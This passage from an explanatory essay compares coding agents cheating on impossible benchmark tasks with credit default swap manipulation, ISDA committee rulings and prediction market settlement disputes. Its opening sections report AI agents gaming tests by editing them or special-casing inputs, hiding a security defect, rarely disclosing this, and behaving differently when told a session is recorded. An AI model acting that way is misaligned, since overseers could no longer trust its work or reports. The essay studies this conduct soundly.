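| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48%, o3 39% |
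| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% |
| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 28–30%, Claude Fable 5 18% |
| Zhong and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, one-off | GPT-5 3% |
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 5.5 43%, Opus 5.5 6%, Haiku 5.5 3% |

The studies used different prompts and tools, so comparisons between them are rough. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer results don't fit that pattern. Fable 5 was the strongest model that Liang and colleagues tested and had the lowest cheating rate, and in Ghosh's study the mid-tier Sonnet cheated far more often than Opus. Some rates remain high, such as the 81% on SWE-bench that Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report in *SpecGuard* for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

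Some of these "impossible" tasks are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, and an agent that repairs a broken file is not really cheating. Biyani and Dvijotham, who altered SWE-bench tests in the same style, found that 51 of 349 altered tests concerned behaviour that the written task never specified, so passing them did not contradict the task. These faults cannot explain GPT-5's 76% pass rate. Suppose 105 of the 349 one-off tasks were faulty in either way and GPT-5 passed them all. It would still have passed about 160 of the other 244, or 66%.

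Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, because an agent has no honest way to pass. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of ordinary coding tasks. It counted violations in 36 of 49 passes by Fable 5 but only 4 of 36 by its successor, Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Rates can evidently change a lot between releases. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents tasks that they can complete honestly, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* summarises that benchmark's finding as a rise from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning. Goodhart's law would lead one to expect such a rise, because reinforcement learning trains a model to score highly.

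### What raised and lowered the rates

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
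| Adding "This session is recorded." | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 37% | 10% |
| Adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 37% | 2% |
| Notes from ten legitimate test repairs | Claude Opus 4.8, conflicting SWE-bench | 29% | 74% |

The first four rows come from Zhong and colleagues. Their strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles but had much less effect on realistic software projects. The option to stop worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and avoided most of that loss, though agents could still write code to suit a particular test.

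Ghosh measured how adding one sentence to the prompt affected cheating. He ran only 60 tasks for each sentence, but a later run reproduced the effect of "This session is recorded." The risk of getting caught may not explain the effect, since the most effective sentence mentioned no observer. Ghosh also gave the model a second tool and falsely told it that nobody recorded what it did there. The model still cheated on some tasks, but never through that tool.

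The last row shows how fragile such improvements may be. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated tests and keep notes for later sessions. The notes often amounted to a rule to update the test whenever it conflicted with the code. With such notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the impossible tasks, while Fable 5's cheating rate barely changed. In a separate set of 50 tasks, the tests were right and the code was faulty. In one of these, the program gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with notes hid this defect in 33 of 60 attempts, mostly by rewriting the test to expect it, while agents without notes hid it in none of 15.

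Biyani and Dvijotham look for the conflict before an agent starts work. Their system translates the written task and the tests separately into a formal language, then looks for a proof that no program can satisfy both. It detected up to 73% of the conflicts in altered SWE-bench tasks and proved up to 51%, provided that the translations were faithful. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also raised a false alarm on 6% of unaltered tasks. A detected conflict can go back to whoever wrote the task, so the agent doesn't have to choose between the written task and the tests.

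### Where the comparison with Hovnanian fails

GSO arranged an event that met the definition of default, without changing the definition. An agent that writes code to recognise a test's input does much the same thing. Editing the test, however, is like GSO changing ISDA's definition after signing the contracts. Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues classified on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. In all 55 cases of cheating in Ghosh's main study, the agent instead left the final tests unchanged and adapted the code to them.

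GSO also planned its default for ten months and took legal advice, whereas the agents in these studies show little sign of planning. In 16 of Ghosh's 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. The agents rarely mentioned what they had done, but all 55 admitted it when Ghosh asked for a final report. In one case, Opus 4.1 defended wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

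GSO had to find a case where the two specifications disagreed and pay to bring it about, whereas the researchers gave the agents such cases from the start. The rates on impossible tasks therefore measure what agents do when the tests and the task conflict, but not how often agents would find or create such conflicts in ordinary work.

A coding agent can't use GSO's best defence either, which is that the sellers of protection had agreed to let the contract's wording decide who got paid. The users in *ImpossibleBench* had made no such agreement, and their instructions put the written task above the tests.

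## Who decides whether the event happened, and what if the thing named no longer exists?

For most credit default swaps, a panel of banks and investment funds that themselves trade the swaps decides whether a credit event has occurred. At the time of the Aon case, each pair of traders resolved its own disputes in court or arbitration. Since 2009, each of five regions has had a *Determinations Committee*, whose rulings bind almost everyone whose contract uses the standard terms.

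In *Strengthening DC Governance*, O'Malia (2025), ISDA's chief executive, writes that swaps could not be cleared without a single ruling for the whole industry. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of each swap, so it can afford to pay one side only if it can collect from the other. If two tribunals could give different answers about the same default, the clearing house might have to pay without being able to collect, as Aon did. A common ruling ensures that contracts with the same wording give the same result, but whether that result matches what happened to the borrower depends on the committee.

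### From question to ruling

Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), a full committee has 15 voting members. Eight global dealers and two regional dealers get their seats based on trading volume, and the other five members are investment firms chosen mostly at random. Clearing houses can join the discussion but don't vote.

The current committees are smaller. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists 11 voting firms from 29 April 2026:

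- seven global dealers: Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas, Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan
- one regional dealer, Mizuho, which sits in every region except Australia and New Zealand
- three investment firms: Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO.

A ruling takes up to four steps.

1. Someone who trades the swaps submits a question, such as whether a failure to pay has occurred, with publicly available evidence.
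2. At least one voting member must agree within two business days to take it up, or two members if the person asking wants to stay anonymous. Otherwise the question lapses. A clearing house can skip this step for borrowers whose swaps it clears.
3. The committee normally votes within two business days of its first meeting. Either answer needs an 80% majority, which means nine of 11 votes.
4. If neither answer gets 80%, three outside reviewers choose the "better answer" by majority, normally within 12 business days. Most are senior lawyers or people with long experience in finance. The committee automatically adopts their decision.

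The fourth step has been used in practice. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reports that the European committee could not reach 80% agreement on whether the Portuguese bank Novo Banco had suffered a governmental intervention, so the question went to outside reviewers.

Once the committee has answered a question, it can vote again only if it learns something new. A trader who loses money through a careless ruling has little recourse, because members accept liability only for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct.

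### Members who hold the contracts

Dealers get seats because they trade the most, which also makes them likely to have a financial stake in the answer. A member may abstain only if it, or a company in its group, is the borrower. Otherwise it must vote, even if it stands to gain or lose from the result. The rule for outside reviewers is stricter, since they must disclose any investment in the borrower and the committee can exclude them for it.

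ISDA (2012) presented the 80% threshold as a safeguard against buyers or sellers of protection dominating the vote. Three of the 11 members can block an answer that would cost them money, but they cannot impose their own, and the question then goes to outsiders. However, the threshold offers no protection if nine members stand to gain from the same answer. It also doesn't catch an honest mistake that nearly all members share, because a question goes to external review only when no answer reaches 80%.

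In 2024, the law firm Linklaters reviewed the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees for ISDA. According to ISDA's *DC Review Report* (2024), the firm's instructions excluded the substance of past decisions, so the review could not establish how often the committees had been wrong. BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024) reports that a later consultation found broad support for a separate governing body and up to three independent committee members. The governing body came first, in July 2025, when the committees amended their rules to create a Governance Committee that now decides on rule changes, according to a statement by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2025).

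The reform has done more to separate the roles than to separate the firms that fill them. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Resolutions in Lieu of Meeting* (2026) lists eight of the 11 current voting firms among the committee's members. None of the 11 is an independent member of the kind the consultation supported.

Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would remove the second step for many widely traded borrowers and have committees publish the key factors behind their rulings. Dissenting views would appear only if all voting members agreed. The Governance Committee put the proposals out for public consultation in April, and in July it also told the committees to draft a way of receiving confidential documents. Published reasons would help outsiders check a ruling, but relying on confidential documents would make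 that harder, even if the ruling was better informed.

### Greece on 1 March and 9 March 2012

In February 2012, Greece asked its private bondholders to accept a 53.5% cut in the face value of their bonds. For every €100 of old bonds, they would get €31.50 of new Greek bonds and €15 of notes from the euro area's rescue fund. The Greek parliament also passed a law that added *collective action clauses* to bonds under Greek law, which let a large enough majority of bondholders force the exchange on everyone else.

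The European committee ruled on 1 March that no credit event had occurred. It found that Greece had not lowered private holders' priority for repayment by giving the European Central Bank a separate exchange that spared its bonds the cut, and that Greece had not made an agreement with private holders that amounted to a restructuring. The new clauses existed, but Greece had not used them, and no holder had yet been forced to take a loss.

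On 9 March Greece used the clauses, and the same committee ruled unanimously that a restructuring had occurred. ISDA (2012) explained that Greece had reduced the right of *all* holders of the affected bonds to receive payments. ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012) adds that the reduction must result from a decline in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition, as it clearly did in Greece's case.

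The two rulings are consistent because the committee was judging different facts. Greece was hardly poorer on 9 March than on 1 March, but the swaps paid because the loss had become compulsory, as Mondaq's *ISDA Determines Credit Event Occurred In Greece* also notes. If so many holders had accepted the offer that Greece could leave the clauses unused, a bank pressured into exchanging its bonds could have lost more than half their face value without any credit event. A bank that had bought swaps to protect itself against Greece not repaying in full would then have found, as Aon did, that its contract covered a narrower event.

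### Old losses and new bonds

The ruling triggered swaps on $3.2 billion of debt, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Confirms Greece Credit Event; USD3.2 Bln In CDS Triggered*. Dealers hold a separate auction of the borrower's bonds to determine how much the swaps pay, and the auction price counts as the debt's current value.

By the time of the auction, most of the bonds that the swaps had protected no longer existed. Greece had exchanged its old Greek-law bonds for the new package on 12 March. The auction took place a week later, instead of the usual month or so after a credit event, to "maximize" the number of bonds that dealers could use, as a Bloomberg report reproduced in Beritabiz's *Economic Calendar* (2012) explains. The new bonds set the price at 21.5% of face value, so the swaps paid 78.5%, or about $2.5 billion.

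That was close to what bondholders had lost, but only by luck. Suppose that all the new bonds trade at the same price *p*, as a percentage of face value, and ignore some smaller items in the package, such as securities linked to Greek economic growth. For each €100 of old bonds, a holder now has

15 + 0.315*p*

and has therefore lost 85 − 0.315*p*. The swap pays 100 − *p*. The two amounts are equal only when *p* is about 21.9.

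| Price of new bonds | Value of package per €100 of old bonds | Holder's loss | Swap payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €15.00 | €85.00 | €100.00 |
| 21.5 (actual) | €21.80 | €78.20 | €78.50 |
| 60 | €33.90 | €66.10 | €40.00 |
| 100 | €46.50 | €53.50 | €0 |

The last row is the most troubling. If investors had been fully confident that Greece would honour its new bonds, the swaps would have paid nothing to people who had just lost over half of their claim. A more successful restructuring would have made the protection worth less. The committee could have been right about the event and the swaps would still have failed as insurance, because the auction valued Greece's new bonds instead of the old ones on which investors had lost money.

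### Delivering the whole package

ISDA dealt with this in its 2014 definitions through *asset package delivery*, which lets a buyer of protection hand over everything that a holder of the old bond received for it. The package counts as having the old bond's face value. In the Greek case, the €31.50 of new bonds and €15 of notes would together have counted as €100 of debt. The payout would then have been 100 − (15 + 0.315*p*), which equals the holder's loss at every price.

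After the SNS Bank expropriation, buyers of protection had no subordinated bonds to deliver. The 2014 rule also covers holders who receive nothing. Their package is valued at zero, so the seller pays the full face value.

Before the change, the swaps relied on whatever eligible debt the borrower had at the time of the auction. Asset package delivery instead starts from a bond that existed before the event and traces what became of it. For governments, ISDA's rules provide for a list, published in advance, of the bonds that the parties may trace in this way. The Determinations Committee must also decide what the package contained.

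The rule covers banks and governments but not ordinary companies, whose debt exchanges can create the same problem. In July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee asked a technical forum to consider extending the rule to European companies, and possibly to North American ones.

### What "subordinated" covered at Credit Suisse

In March 2023 UBS took over its failing rival Credit Suisse in a deal arranged by the Swiss state. Holders of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds lost all $17 billion, as Elisei reported for Reuters. Banks issue AT1 bonds to absorb losses in a crisis, and the bonds rank below almost all of a bank's other debt. In May an investor asked the European committee whether the write-down was a governmental intervention that triggered swaps on Credit Suisse's subordinated debt.

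These swaps covered only debts that ranked at least as high as a particular reference bond, which was itself subordinated. To an ordinary reader the answer looks like yes, because the AT1 bonds were subordinated and a state regulator had ordered the write-down, but those facts don't show that the bonds ranked high enough. The committee's page on the question, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Has a Governmental Intervention Credit Event occurred with respect to Credit Suisse*, shows that even the investor who asked saw the ranking as the point to settle.

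The investor argued that the AT1 bonds ranked equally with the reference bond. The committee examined the ranking clauses and disagreed. It found that holders of the reference bond were "priority creditors" compared with AT1 holders, which made the AT1 bonds "excluded obligations", according to Swissinfo's *CDS panel*. All 11 members voted no on 17 May. The committee therefore never had to decide whether a governmental intervention had occurred, as noted by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law.

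Credit Suisse had issued the reference bond in 2000 and it had matured in 2020, so the committee was comparing the AT1 bonds with a bond that had not existed for almost three years. This was less of a problem than in Greece because rank depends on a bond's terms, which anyone can still read after the bank has repaid it, whereas a bond can only be priced while someone can still buy it.

The day after the ruling, the committee received a second question about whether the same events amounted to a bankruptcy. A credit event normally counts only if someone raises it within 60 days, and this question arrived with one day to spare, according to CDBF's *Continuation and end of Credit Default Swaps on Credit Suisse*. The committee again voted no, 11 to 0. The borrower, Credit Suisse Group, ceased to exist when it merged into UBS on 12 June, and the committee had to consider whether UBS Group was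 its sole successor under the swaps.

### A court cancels the write-down

In October 2025 a Swiss court cancelled the regulator's order to write down Credit Suisse's AT1 debt. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, reported that the ruling might or might not leave UBS owing billions. The dispute was still pending a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). By then, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had backed the government in a related case about cancelled bonuses at Credit Suisse.

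The cancellation gives the committee no good reason to change its answer. The committee ruled on the rank of the AT1 bonds, which is the same whether or not the write-down was lawful. A court judgment might count as new information, but it would concern a question the committee never reached.

A yes in 2023 would have caused more trouble. Auctions normally take place within about a month of the request, so sellers would have paid that summer, more than two years before the court acted. If the court's decision then stood, they would have paid for a write-down that should never have happened legally.

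A resolution function assigns its answer to a complete outcome, including anything that courts decide later. The committee had seen only the first two months of this outcome. It couldn't have waited for the rest, because traders need to know within weeks whether they owe money. So in practice, payment on the swaps depends on whether an event has occurred *on the evidence available at the time of the ruling*. That condition has a different YES-region from one based on the courts' final decisions.

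### When the ruling becomes part of the specification

Let E be the condition that a credit event, as the definitions describe it, has occurred. Let R be the condition that the committee has ruled that one occurred. Traders usually talk as if their swaps pay on E, but under the standard terms it is R that decides. The disagreement region of E and R contains three kinds of outcome:

- The committee says yes, although no credit event occurred.
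- The committee says no, although one did.
- A credit event occurs, but nobody asks in time or no member agrees to take up the question.

A swap's payment will match the committee's ruling, because the ruling caused the payment. The match confirms that the parties followed R, but it is evidence about E only to the extent that the committee is reliable. A thousand swaps that all pay after one ruling provide no more evidence about E than the ruling does. To check E, an auditor has to go back to the bond's terms and the borrower's payments, and be willing to conclude that the committee was wrong.

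A decision can be final without being infallible, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A game's scorer may have the last word, but players can still say that he misapplied the scoring rule. They could not say this if the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says. Similarly, one could argue that the committee cannot be wrong if the contract simply means "whatever the committee rules".

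The Determinations Committee is final in Hart's sense. Under ISDA's rules, members must decide on the basis of the definitions, so E remains the standard for judging their work. But payment depends on R even when the committee gets E wrong. A bank that buys protection on a loan wants to be paid when the borrower defaults, and it accepts R as a substitute for E because it expects the two conditions to agree.

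That expectation can be manipulated like any other proxy. GSO tried to profit by getting Hovnanian to miss a payment. A trader paid on R could instead try to influence how the committee reads the definitions, and some traders have a vote. No vote described here shows that this has happened. The Greek and Credit Suisse rulings were unanimous, and each rested on a clause that outsiders could read.

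Contracts can keep E and R distinct by letting a court overrule the adjudicator. Aon's contracts had no committee, and the courts took nearly seven years to decide whether SG owed Aon money, whereas the committee ruled on Greece the same day.

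## How often do two descriptions of one event come apart, and can software tell?

Prediction markets on the same event seldom settle in opposite ways. Software can find most of the contracts that cover the same event, but it is less reliable at identifying the few that will settle differently. Credit default swaps share standard definitions and a committee, but each prediction market platform writes its own rules and settles its own contracts. One election can have several contracts and several rulings, so researchers can count how often the rulings match.

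The two largest platforms settle contracts differently. At Kalshi, an American exchange, staff decide each outcome. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer stands unless someone else challenges it. A challenge can lead to a vote among people who hold UMA, a digital token. On either platform, a "yes" share normally pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%.

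### From ten billion pairs to 1,501 groups

Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. They left out sports, play-money sites and very small platforms. Their formal definition treats two markets as concerning the same event only if they have the same YES-region. Checking every market against every other would take on the order of ten billion comparisons, so they reduced the number of candidate pairs in three stages.

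1. **Filters.** The two markets had to come from different platforms, belong to the same one of 20 subject categories and be open at overlapping times. This left roughly 10,000 candidates for each market.
2. **Nearest neighbours.** An embedding model from OpenAI turned each market's title, description and settlement details into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. For each market, the researchers kept the 20 candidates with the most similar lists.
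3. **Comparison by a language model.** The model first threw out candidates that were clearly different. It then compared the settlement rules of the rest and judged whether the two markets were equivalent or one was a narrower version of the other.

About 6% of the events had a related market on another platform. The software found 1,501 groups of equivalent markets, containing 6,709 matching pairs. It also found 6,421 pairs in which every outcome that settles one market YES also settles the other YES, but not vice versa. By this classification, nearly half of the related pairs would settle differently in at least some outcomes.

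### How good were the matches?

One person labelled 1,000 candidate pairs and agreed with the software almost perfectly, but nearly all of those pairs were obviously unrelated. For 1,000 harder pairs, taken from the last stage, kappa was 0.94. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.94 means 97% agreement.

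Gebele and Matthes also report a false positive rate below 2%, but they don't say what it is a percentage of. The nearest-neighbour stage produced about two million pairs (20 for each event), and 2% of those would be 40,000 false matches, three times the total number of related pairs the software found. They more likely mean that fewer than 2% of the reported matches were wrong, which would still allow for about 130 false pairs among the 6,709.

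The researchers report that 99.9% of the true matches were among the 20 nearest neighbours. That figure is reassuring only if they also looked for matches beyond those 20, because a match ranked 21st would never have reached the language model.

### Central Park and LaGuardia

Finally, Gebele and Matthes compared the settlement rules and, where they could, the actual results of the markets labelled equivalent, and found one exception. Kalshi's market on the highest temperature in New York uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations frequently record different temperatures. If Central Park reaches 84°F and LaGuardia 86°F, a contract on a high above 85°F settles "no" on Kalshi and "yes" on Polymarket. Both the software and the human annotator had missed this. A high kappa doesn't rule out such errors, because it measures agreement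 between raters, who can agree on a wrong label.

The software's mistake may have come from its instructions. The researchers told the language model to ignore "alternate but standard data sources", which fairly describes two official weather stations. They also told it to ignore "contrived edge cases" and to accept two markets as equivalent if they would settle the same way in all realistic scenarios.

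The method therefore uses three standards. The formal definition requires equivalence, the language model screened for probable agreement, and the check on actual results could show only that contracts had agreed so far. Ignoring contrived cases is reasonable for someone comparing prices, since almost no two contracts match in every conceivable outcome, but it is a bad policy when someone can profit from a disagreement, as GSO tried to do at Hovnanian.

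Disagreement between the temperature markets was also unusually easy to detect, because the platforms offer a new market every day. If the two stations' readings fall on opposite sides of a threshold on one day in five, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 30 days is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A presidential election provides one observation every four years, so finding only one exception is weak evidence about pairs of contracts on one-time events.

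### One result out of six

The 2024 election shows how little a single result can establish. Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on news organisations calling the race, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated. Gebele and Matthes treat the outcomes that pay YES on Kalshi as a strict subset of those that pay YES on Polymarket, although they concede in a footnote that a candidate whom the networks had declared the loser could still take office. Fortune (2024) reported that if the media did not call the race, Polymarket would wait and pay on whoever was inaugurated.

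| Media call | Who takes office | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Trump | yes | yes |
| Trump | Someone else | yes | no |
| Harris | Trump | no | yes |
| Harris | Someone else | no | no |
| None | Trump | yes | yes |
| None | Someone else | no | no |

Some outcomes pay "yes" on both platforms, but each platform also pays "yes" on at least one outcome where the other does not. Only the outcome in the top row occurred, and both platforms paid "yes". They would also have done so if the contracts had been equivalent, or if every outcome that pays "yes" on Kalshi really did pay "yes" on Polymarket.

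### What a gap of three cents can mean

Equivalent contracts should have nearly equal prices, but Gebele and Matthes found that even the most heavily traded pairs typically stayed 2–4% apart after trading costs. In the 2024 election, the gap between Polymarket and Kalshi averaged about 3 cents before election night and at times reached 7. They say such gaps exist mainly because a trader exploiting one has to leave money on both platforms until the contracts settle.

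Another possible explanation is that traders are pricing in a disagreement. Suppose someone buys "yes" on contract A and "no" on contract B for 97 cents in total. If both contracts settle the same way, the trader collects $1. If only A settles "yes", both bets win and pay $2, and if only B does, both lose. The expected profit in dollars is therefore

0.03 + P(A only) − P(B only).

A 3% chance that only B settles "yes" is enough to cancel the profit. Tying up 97 cents for six months at 4% annual interest also costs about 2 cents. As with Aon's two premiums, the gap is a reason to read the clauses, but it isn't enough to establish the cause. Gebele and Matthes found that one platform's price was often higher for most of a pair's life, which fits their explanation but also fits a contract with a larger YES-region.

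They also simulated a trader who, from 2022, always bought the equivalent pair with the highest annual return and held it until settlement. The trader gained 1,219% in 800 days from only 15 trades, or about 19% per trade if all the proceeds went into the next one. A strategy that seeks the highest returns will also tend to pick the pairs most likely to have a hidden difference, because traders who have noticed the difference will stay away. Fifteen successful trades don't rule this out, since even if each pair had a 5% chance of settling against the trader, the chance of none doing so would be 46%.

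### Khamenei and the clause about death

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader. People had traded about $50 million on Kalshi's market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", according to the newsletter article *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. Many who had bet on "yes" thought they had won. But Kalshi's rules made an exception for a leader who left "solely because they have died". In that case, the exchange would pay both sides at the last price before the death.

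That price was about 2 cents for "yes". Kalshi also refunded all fees and compensated people who had bought at higher prices after the strikes began. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that exchanges regulated in the United States may not list a market that settles directly on someone's death, as DL News reported in *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt*. Traders still brought a class action for $54 million, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*.

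Polymarket's international site is outside American regulation, and its contract had no such exception. Traders had bet more than $115 million on whether Khamenei would be "out" by 28 February, the day of the strikes. By 3 March, Polymarket had paid neither side because traders were arguing over the timing of the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

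A trader who had read only the titles could have tried to combine the two markets. On the eve of the strikes, "yes" cost about 1 cent on Polymarket and "no" cost about 98 cents on Kalshi, so the trader could have bought both for about 99 cents and expected to collect exactly $1. Kalshi paid "no" holders 98 cents, so if Polymarket paid "yes", the trader would instead collect $1.98. A trader with the opposite bets would collect 2 cents, and Kalshi's compensation wouldn't have helped, because the loss would have been on Polymarket.

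The exception gave Kalshi's contract a third possible result besides yes and no, a payment that depended on the market price. A resolution function that returns only yes or no can't represent this. Checking whether two such contracts are equivalent requires comparing the amount each would pay in every outcome.

### Did Cardi B perform?

Three weeks earlier, the rapper Cardi B had appeared in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced and mouthed words without a microphone, and nobody could tell whether she was singing. People had bet $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform and over $10 million on a Polymarket contract, as Cohen reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (2026).

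Kalshi's rules seemed to support both answers. *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* points out that one passage listed dancing as a way to perform, while another excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". In *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*, a Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News that the rules were clear and the doubt was over whether she had sung. If so, the condition was well defined, but Kalshi couldn't tell whether Cardi B had met it.

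Kalshi used a clause that gave it discretion in ambiguous cases and paid the last traded price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". One trader who had expected $5,000 received $1,300 and complained to the CFTC. Polymarket's contract required only that she perform "live and in person". Someone disputed the proposed "yes", but Polymarket eventually paid it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

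Paying out at the last price made more sense for the Khamenei market than for the Cardi B market. The 2-cent Khamenei price was set before the strikes and reflected the chance that he would leave office. Trading on Cardi B continued for more than half an hour after the show. By then everyone had seen what she did, so the price mostly reflected guesses about how Kalshi would rule, and Kalshi then based its ruling on that price.

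### Four causes of divergence

| Cause | What can differ | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | Who or what supplies the answer | Central Park or LaGuardia |
| Cutoff time | When the event must have happened | Whether Khamenei was out by 28 February |
| Exceptions | Which outcomes get special treatment | Kalshi's clause about death |
| Vague predicates | Which cases a word covers | "Performs" |

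A single event can fall into more than one category. In the 2024 election, for example, the two platforms relied on different sources, whose answers would come more than two months apart.

A contract can also fail to name a source. In April 2026, Kalshi offered a market on whether a Claude model would be "the top-ranked AI model" at a certain time, without naming a leaderboard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, excluded the market because its rule was too incomplete to forecast the outcome.

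Gebele and Matthes list the first three causes, and software can look for all of them by comparing the contracts' wording. Vague predicates are harder to check because two contracts can use the same word and still settle differently if their adjudicators read it differently. Polymarket traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a "suit" before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and after a dispute the market settled "no". In June 2026 traders disagreed about whether an agreement that included a 60-day ceasefire was a "permanent" peace deal between the United States and Iran. That market was worth $120 million, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*.

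Steptoe advises platforms to define key terms, name their sources and test each contract against cases such as a surprise appearance before trading opens. This advice is almost the opposite of telling a language model to ignore edge cases.

### A stricter standard for a match

*Two Models of Event Finality* (Nechepurenko, 2026) sets much stricter requirements for matching contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi. The contracts must satisfy eight criteria, which cover details like rounding, time zones, cancelled events and figures that a source later corrects. They must also pay the same amount in every relevant outcome. Similar wording can suggest a pair but is never enough to confirm one, and two reviewers judge each pair independently. Under these requirements, neither the temperature markets nor the Khamenei markets would count as a match. Nechepurenko hasn't yet reported any matched pairs,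 so it isn't known how many would pass.

Two equivalent contracts are certain to have the same actual result only if both platforms apply their rules correctly, so his claim that they must is too strong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 Polymarket market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal before April. It settled "yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. An identical contract on a platform that made no mistake would have settled "no". Different results are therefore evidence, but not proof, that two contracts differ.

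The rules can also change after a market opens. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), Nechepurenko examined 185,550 Polymarket questions and found 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifications are rare, but two contracts that matched at opening may differ by settlement, so a comparison has to use the latest version of both.

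### Language models as judges of disputes

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could predict disputes and resolve them. In October 2025 they collected 140,582 Polymarket events, 558 of which users had disputed. To test prediction, they mixed 549 of the disputed events with an equal number of undisputed ones and gave four models only the rules and dates. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

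Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend mostly on what happens in the world, not on how clearly the rules are written. Their result may have a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their own Polymarket data arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. A model that reads only the contract has little chance of predicting such challenges, because they have little to do with what the contract means. A fairer test would use only disputes over meaning.

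The models did much better once a dispute had begun. Wen and colleagues let five models search the web, told them to use only information from before the final decision, and asked how 259 disputed markets should settle. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, giving the same answer as Polymarket in 232 cases, or 90%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones might do better.

The 90% is hard to interpret because Wen and colleagues don't report how often a model would have been right by always giving the more common answer. They also measured agreement with Polymarket's rulings, which may be wrong. In *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, Finance Magnates cites a Bloomberg finding that nine accounts control more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes. Token holders may also have bets on the markets they vote on, much like the members of a Determinations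 Committee. A model that matched every vote would repeat any mistakes the voters made.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explores having several language models settle a market together. This should help when the models make different mistakes, but it would help less in a case like the New York temperature, where a person and a language model independently missed the same difference. Liu and colleagues instead propose that token holders vote first and that anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can put up a bond to have a trusted reviewer check it. Voters who backed a wrong answer would lose money, some of which would go to the traders they had harmed.

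### The regulator's rules of 2026

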